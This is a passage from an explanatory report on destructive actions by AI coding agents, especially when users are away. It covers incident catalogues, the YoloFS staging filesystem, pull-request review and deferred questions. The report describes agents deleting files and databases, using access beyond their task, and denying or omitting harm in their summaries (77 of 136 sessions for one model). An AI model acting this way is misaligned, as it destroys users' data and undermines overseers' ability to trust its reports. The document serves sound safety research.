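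The same mistake can do more damage when an agent has wider access. An agent that misunderstands "clean up" can do little harm in an empty test folder but a great deal with the password to a live database. In the filesystem study, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Many of the incidents in real use that Wang and colleagues catalogued also depended on access the agent didn't need for its task, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found. If companies gave agents more access of this kind in 2026, attended and unattended incidents would both have increased, but the catalogues don't measure access over time. Kumar and colleagues could not establish which tools the agent could use for any of their 487 records.

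The effect of reporting is the hardest to assess. Journalists now treat an agent that deletes a database as news, and victims know that others will recognise what happened to them. Researchers who search the web in autumn 2026 may also find recent stories more easily than those from early 2025. A few active publishers can change a catalogue considerably. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources from their main comparison, the share of records with realised harm rose from 24% to 40%.

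Incidents may also be reported more reliably when the user is present, which could hide an effect of absence. A person who watches an agent delete a folder knows at once what happened. Someone who returns in the morning may blame a disk fault or not notice the loss for months, and the agent's own summary may not help. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. On the other hand, an overnight loss makes a better headline than a mistake the user approved, so unattended incidents could instead be over-represented.

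This evidence suggests that the absence of a person may have contributed to the growth in destructive incidents but is unlikely to be its main cause. A doubling in the share of unattended runs can't account for the growth, and people who are present often approve the harmful action anyway. More use and wider access could explain the growth without such unusual assumptions, although the evidence for their size is just as limited. By this calculation, absence could have played a larger role if truly unattended runs were rare until recently.

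### The missing data

If absence were driving the growth, unattended sessions should make up a rising share of the incidents. In the example with r at 5, that share would go from 56% to 77% as the unattended share of sessions doubled. If more use or more reporting were the only cause, and affected both kinds of session equally, the share would stay the same. Checking this requires only one extra label on each incident, but the existing catalogues don't have it:

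| Catalogue | Incidents or reports | Nearest information about the person's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 199 | Whether a high-impact action lacked a check |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | How much the agent did by itself |
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 | Whether auto-approval contributed |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 | Write access, tool calls and terminal commands |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | Whether the user or the agent led the work |

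The catalogues also overlap. The Replit deletion appears in at least three of them, so five catalogues that agree are not five independent pieces of evidence.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues list several fields missing from the two public repositories, including the agent's autonomy level, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. To help show the effect of a person's absence, a report would also include the permission mode, whether someone could have replied within a few minutes, and whether the agent had asked a question that nobody answered. Without that last detail, readers can't tell whether the person missed a chance to answer a question or a chance to stop an action.

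Vendors could estimate r without publishing their total number of sessions. For each session that ended in a destructive incident, a vendor could pick several ordinary sessions from the same product and month, with similar tasks and access, then compare the share of each group that was unattended. Suppose 60% of incident sessions and 30% of ordinary ones were unattended. The odds would be 60/40 and 30/70, a ratio of 3.5, so unattended sessions would be about 3.5 times as risky.

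The company would also have to compare runs of similar length, because longer runs include more actions, and the effect of those actions would otherwise be mixed with the effect of the user's absence. Its logs would show how long ago the user last typed something, how quickly they had answered earlier prompts, and whether a question was still unanswered when the agent deleted the files, but not whether the user was in the room.

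## YoloFS: letting the agent proceed and asking afterwards

After collecting their 290 reports of file misuse, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lets an agent change files without asking first. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores files and handles every request to read or change them. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes provisional until the user reviews them. A user who was asleep when the agent deleted a file can still decide in the morning whether to accept the deletion.

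YoloFS can record a file change whatever command the agent used, because every program has to go through the filesystem to change a file. Permission prompts and command filters, by contrast, depend on the text of the command.

### Staging, snapshots and access rules

YoloFS runs on Linux, on top of the computer's ordinary filesystem, and covers the whole disk, not just the project folder. When the agent changes an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a holding area and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent and leaves the original in place. Zhong and colleagues call this staging. The agent's later commands work on the staged version, so the deletion looks real to the agent.

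At the end of the session, YoloFS lists the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes to the real disk, abort the session and discard them, or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit or abort its own changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent recognises damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Some older filesystems can restore a snapshot, but they discard all changes made after it. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, discarding those changes would erase the evidence of the mistake. YoloFS keeps them, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if going back was wrong.

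Snapshots don't help when an agent reads a password, because nothing can undo the reading. YoloFS therefore has rules for files and folders: allow, deny, read-only, ask before any access, or ask before writing. When a command triggers an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the file and the operation. The user can answer for that one access or make the answer a lasting rule.

Developers often rely on git to recover lost work, but git protects only the files they have added to it. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as happened to the developer who lost the 48,000 files. YoloFS would stage that deletion like any other, though it could not have run on that developer's Windows computer.

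### A deletion at one in the morning

Suppose a user asks an agent to package a project for release and goes to bed. At 1 a.m. the agent runs `make package`, a command from Zhong and colleagues' demonstration. The command creates a `release` folder with 47 files, adds five lines to the README and deletes the `src` folder and its 47 source files.

| Moment | What the agent sees | What is on the real disk |
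| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the command | `src` | `src` |
| After the command | `release`, but no `src` | `src`, but no `release` |
| If the agent goes back to the snapshot | `src` | `src` |
| In the morning, before the user decides | The staged result of the night's work | `src`, unchanged |

The summary after the command shows the agent that the source files are gone. If the agent recognises this as a mistake, it can go back, read the script and find another way to build the package. In the morning the user can review the result and the abandoned attempt.

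If the agent treats the deletion as a normal part of packaging, it continues. The user then sees the deleted `src` folder in the list of changes and can abort, which keeps every source file intact but discards any good work that followed the deletion. To keep that work, the user could copy `src` from the real disk to a safe place before committing.

Staging also makes late warnings useful. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, gives no credit for a warning that comes after a consequential action. That is sensible on an ordinary disk, but with YoloFS a warning about deleted files is still in time if the user reads it before committing.

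### Eleven hidden side effects and 112 routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command does hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deletes documentation. The agent could read the script beforehand in some projects, while in others the damage came from a compiled program without its source code. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for damage. A program answered permission prompts in place of the user, following a fixed policy that usually allowed the action.

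The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, along with three other harnesses. Each of the 112 routine tasks in a second set required one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent and model | Result on the 11 projects | Routine tasks completed | Interruptions per routine task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent undid the damage in 8, YoloFS kept it staged in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
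| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash preview | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's questions were less useful than they appear in the table. It asked whether to run each command outside its sandbox, but the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files, so a real user might well have approved it.

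In the eight projects where Claude undid the damage, the damage didn't fit the program's job. For example, a linter, which checks code for errors, deleted two files. Claude found this unusual for a linter and undid the deletion. In the other three projects, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and then deleted the original, which Claude noticed but accepted as normal.

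This suggests that a list of effects helps an agent catch surprises, such as a script that follows links into live files. It should help much less with a vague request. An agent that misreads "clean up" will see that it deleted what it meant to, and will have no reason to undo it. The user has to catch that mistake in review, and nobody has tested how well people do this with YoloFS. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts the damage as caught in all 11 projects, but in three of them the damage could still be undone and had not actually been caught.

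The projects were also tiny, with at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. With 11 tasks, the true rate of self-correction on tasks like these could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

On routine tasks inside the project folder, Claude Code asked the user 0.8 times per task without YoloFS and never with it. Outside the folder, the rate fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. An overnight job that stays in its own folder could therefore run without asking the user anything, but one that needs other files would probably still make requests while nobody is awake to answer them.

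### What a review in the morning can miss

Staging covers only files. It can't recall an email or reverse a request to an outside service, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database. A database server on the same computer could also be a gap, because a server running outside YoloFS writes directly to the real disk. In the branch example, YoloFS would stage the deletion of the local copies, but the copies on the shared server would be deleted immediately.

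A request to read or change a protected file still needs an answer from a person. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access and shows the agent the refusal. This is safe, but the job may remain unfinished. The tests don't show how often this would happen, since the simulated user was always available to answer. A user can set broader rules beforehand, but has to guess which files the agent will need. A rule that is too broad could expose a secret.

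For changes that YoloFS does stage, the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the list. The figures from the branch example can show how much this matters if they are applied to files on the user's own disk. The broad reading is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong deletion costs 10,000, and waiting until morning for an answer costs 400. Suppose that reviewing the changes costs 10 and undoing a wrong deletion costs 100. If the user misses a share m of wrong deletions, the expected cost of letting the agent delete provisionally is

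10 + 0.05 × [100(1 − m) + 10,000m]

A user who misses one wrong deletion in ten has an expected loss of about 65, compared with 400 from waiting. For a user who misses 86.4%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, the expected loss is about 443, slightly worse than waiting. The two options are equal when the user misses about 78%. If the agent has noticed the ambiguity and a harmless narrow reading exists, acting on that reading still has the lowest expected loss, at 19.

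People may read a list of changed files more carefully than a series of prompts, because the list shows effects instead of commands and appears only once. But an overnight run can change thousands of files, and a user who needs the result that morning may commit the changes without reading the list.

The list also doesn't show why the agent chose those files. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models stated the assumptions they had made, while Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing information without asking or mentioning it. These weren't file-deletion tasks, but a user reviewing deletions afterwards would also need to know the agent's assumptions. A note such as "I treated branches with no changes since June as old" would give them something specific to correct.

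### Pull requests and recorded questions

Some background agents don't work on the user's disk. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says the agent works in a temporary environment, where it can change a project's code, run tests, and then open a pull request for people to review. GitHub's *Application card* adds that the agent can't push directly to the project's default branch, and that each of its commits links to a log of the session. If the agent misreads "clean up" and deletes the wrong code, the deletion doesn't reach the default branch until someone merges it.

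This protects a shared project well, but covers less than YoloFS. The agent can change only one repository per task, so it can't tidy a user's home folder. Sessions also last at most 59 minutes, which rules out a single all-night run.

A pull request can still get a careless review. GitHub warns that people may accept incorrect output because the mistakes are hard to detect. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count, so someone else must also approve the change. That reviewer may notice a bug but won't know what the requester meant by "old".

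An agent can also leave the doubtful step undone and record a question. Anthropic documents a way to do this in headless runs of Claude Code:

1. The agent calls the question tool.
2. A hook, a small program that runs before the tool call, returns "defer".
3. The harness ends the turn without executing the call and saves the question with the session.
4. The application that started the run shows the question to the user.
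5. When the user answers, the application resumes the session and the hook supplies the answer.

The question has no time limit, although Claude Code deletes saved sessions after 30 days by default. A hook can also defer an ordinary tool call, such as a command to delete branches on a shared server, if the developer has written a rule that recognises the command. This works even if the agent has no doubt. An overnight run could therefore stage file changes and defer risky calls to outside services.

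Deferral has two practical weaknesses. If the model makes several tool calls at once, the harness ignores the deferral and sends the calls through the normal permission process. The run also stops at the deferred call, so a question at 1 a.m. can leave the agent idle for the rest of the night.

The agent would lose less time if it continued with work that didn't depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can submit a question, carry on with other work and search existing records for the answer. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

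Searching becomes less promising after each failure. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With the case study's values of p = 0.3 and α = 0.8, the chance falls from 24% on the first search to about 6% on the second. In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person may answer while it works.

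In the case study, GPT-6.1 Sol agents had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching had a high cost, coordinating the agents' questions reduced costs by an average of 11.2% compared with deciding separately for each agent, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The paper's model treats the person's availability as random from one period to the next, whereas a real user might be asleep for eight hours. Its costs include delay, searching and the person's attention, but not damage from wrong guesses, because its agents never act on a guess.
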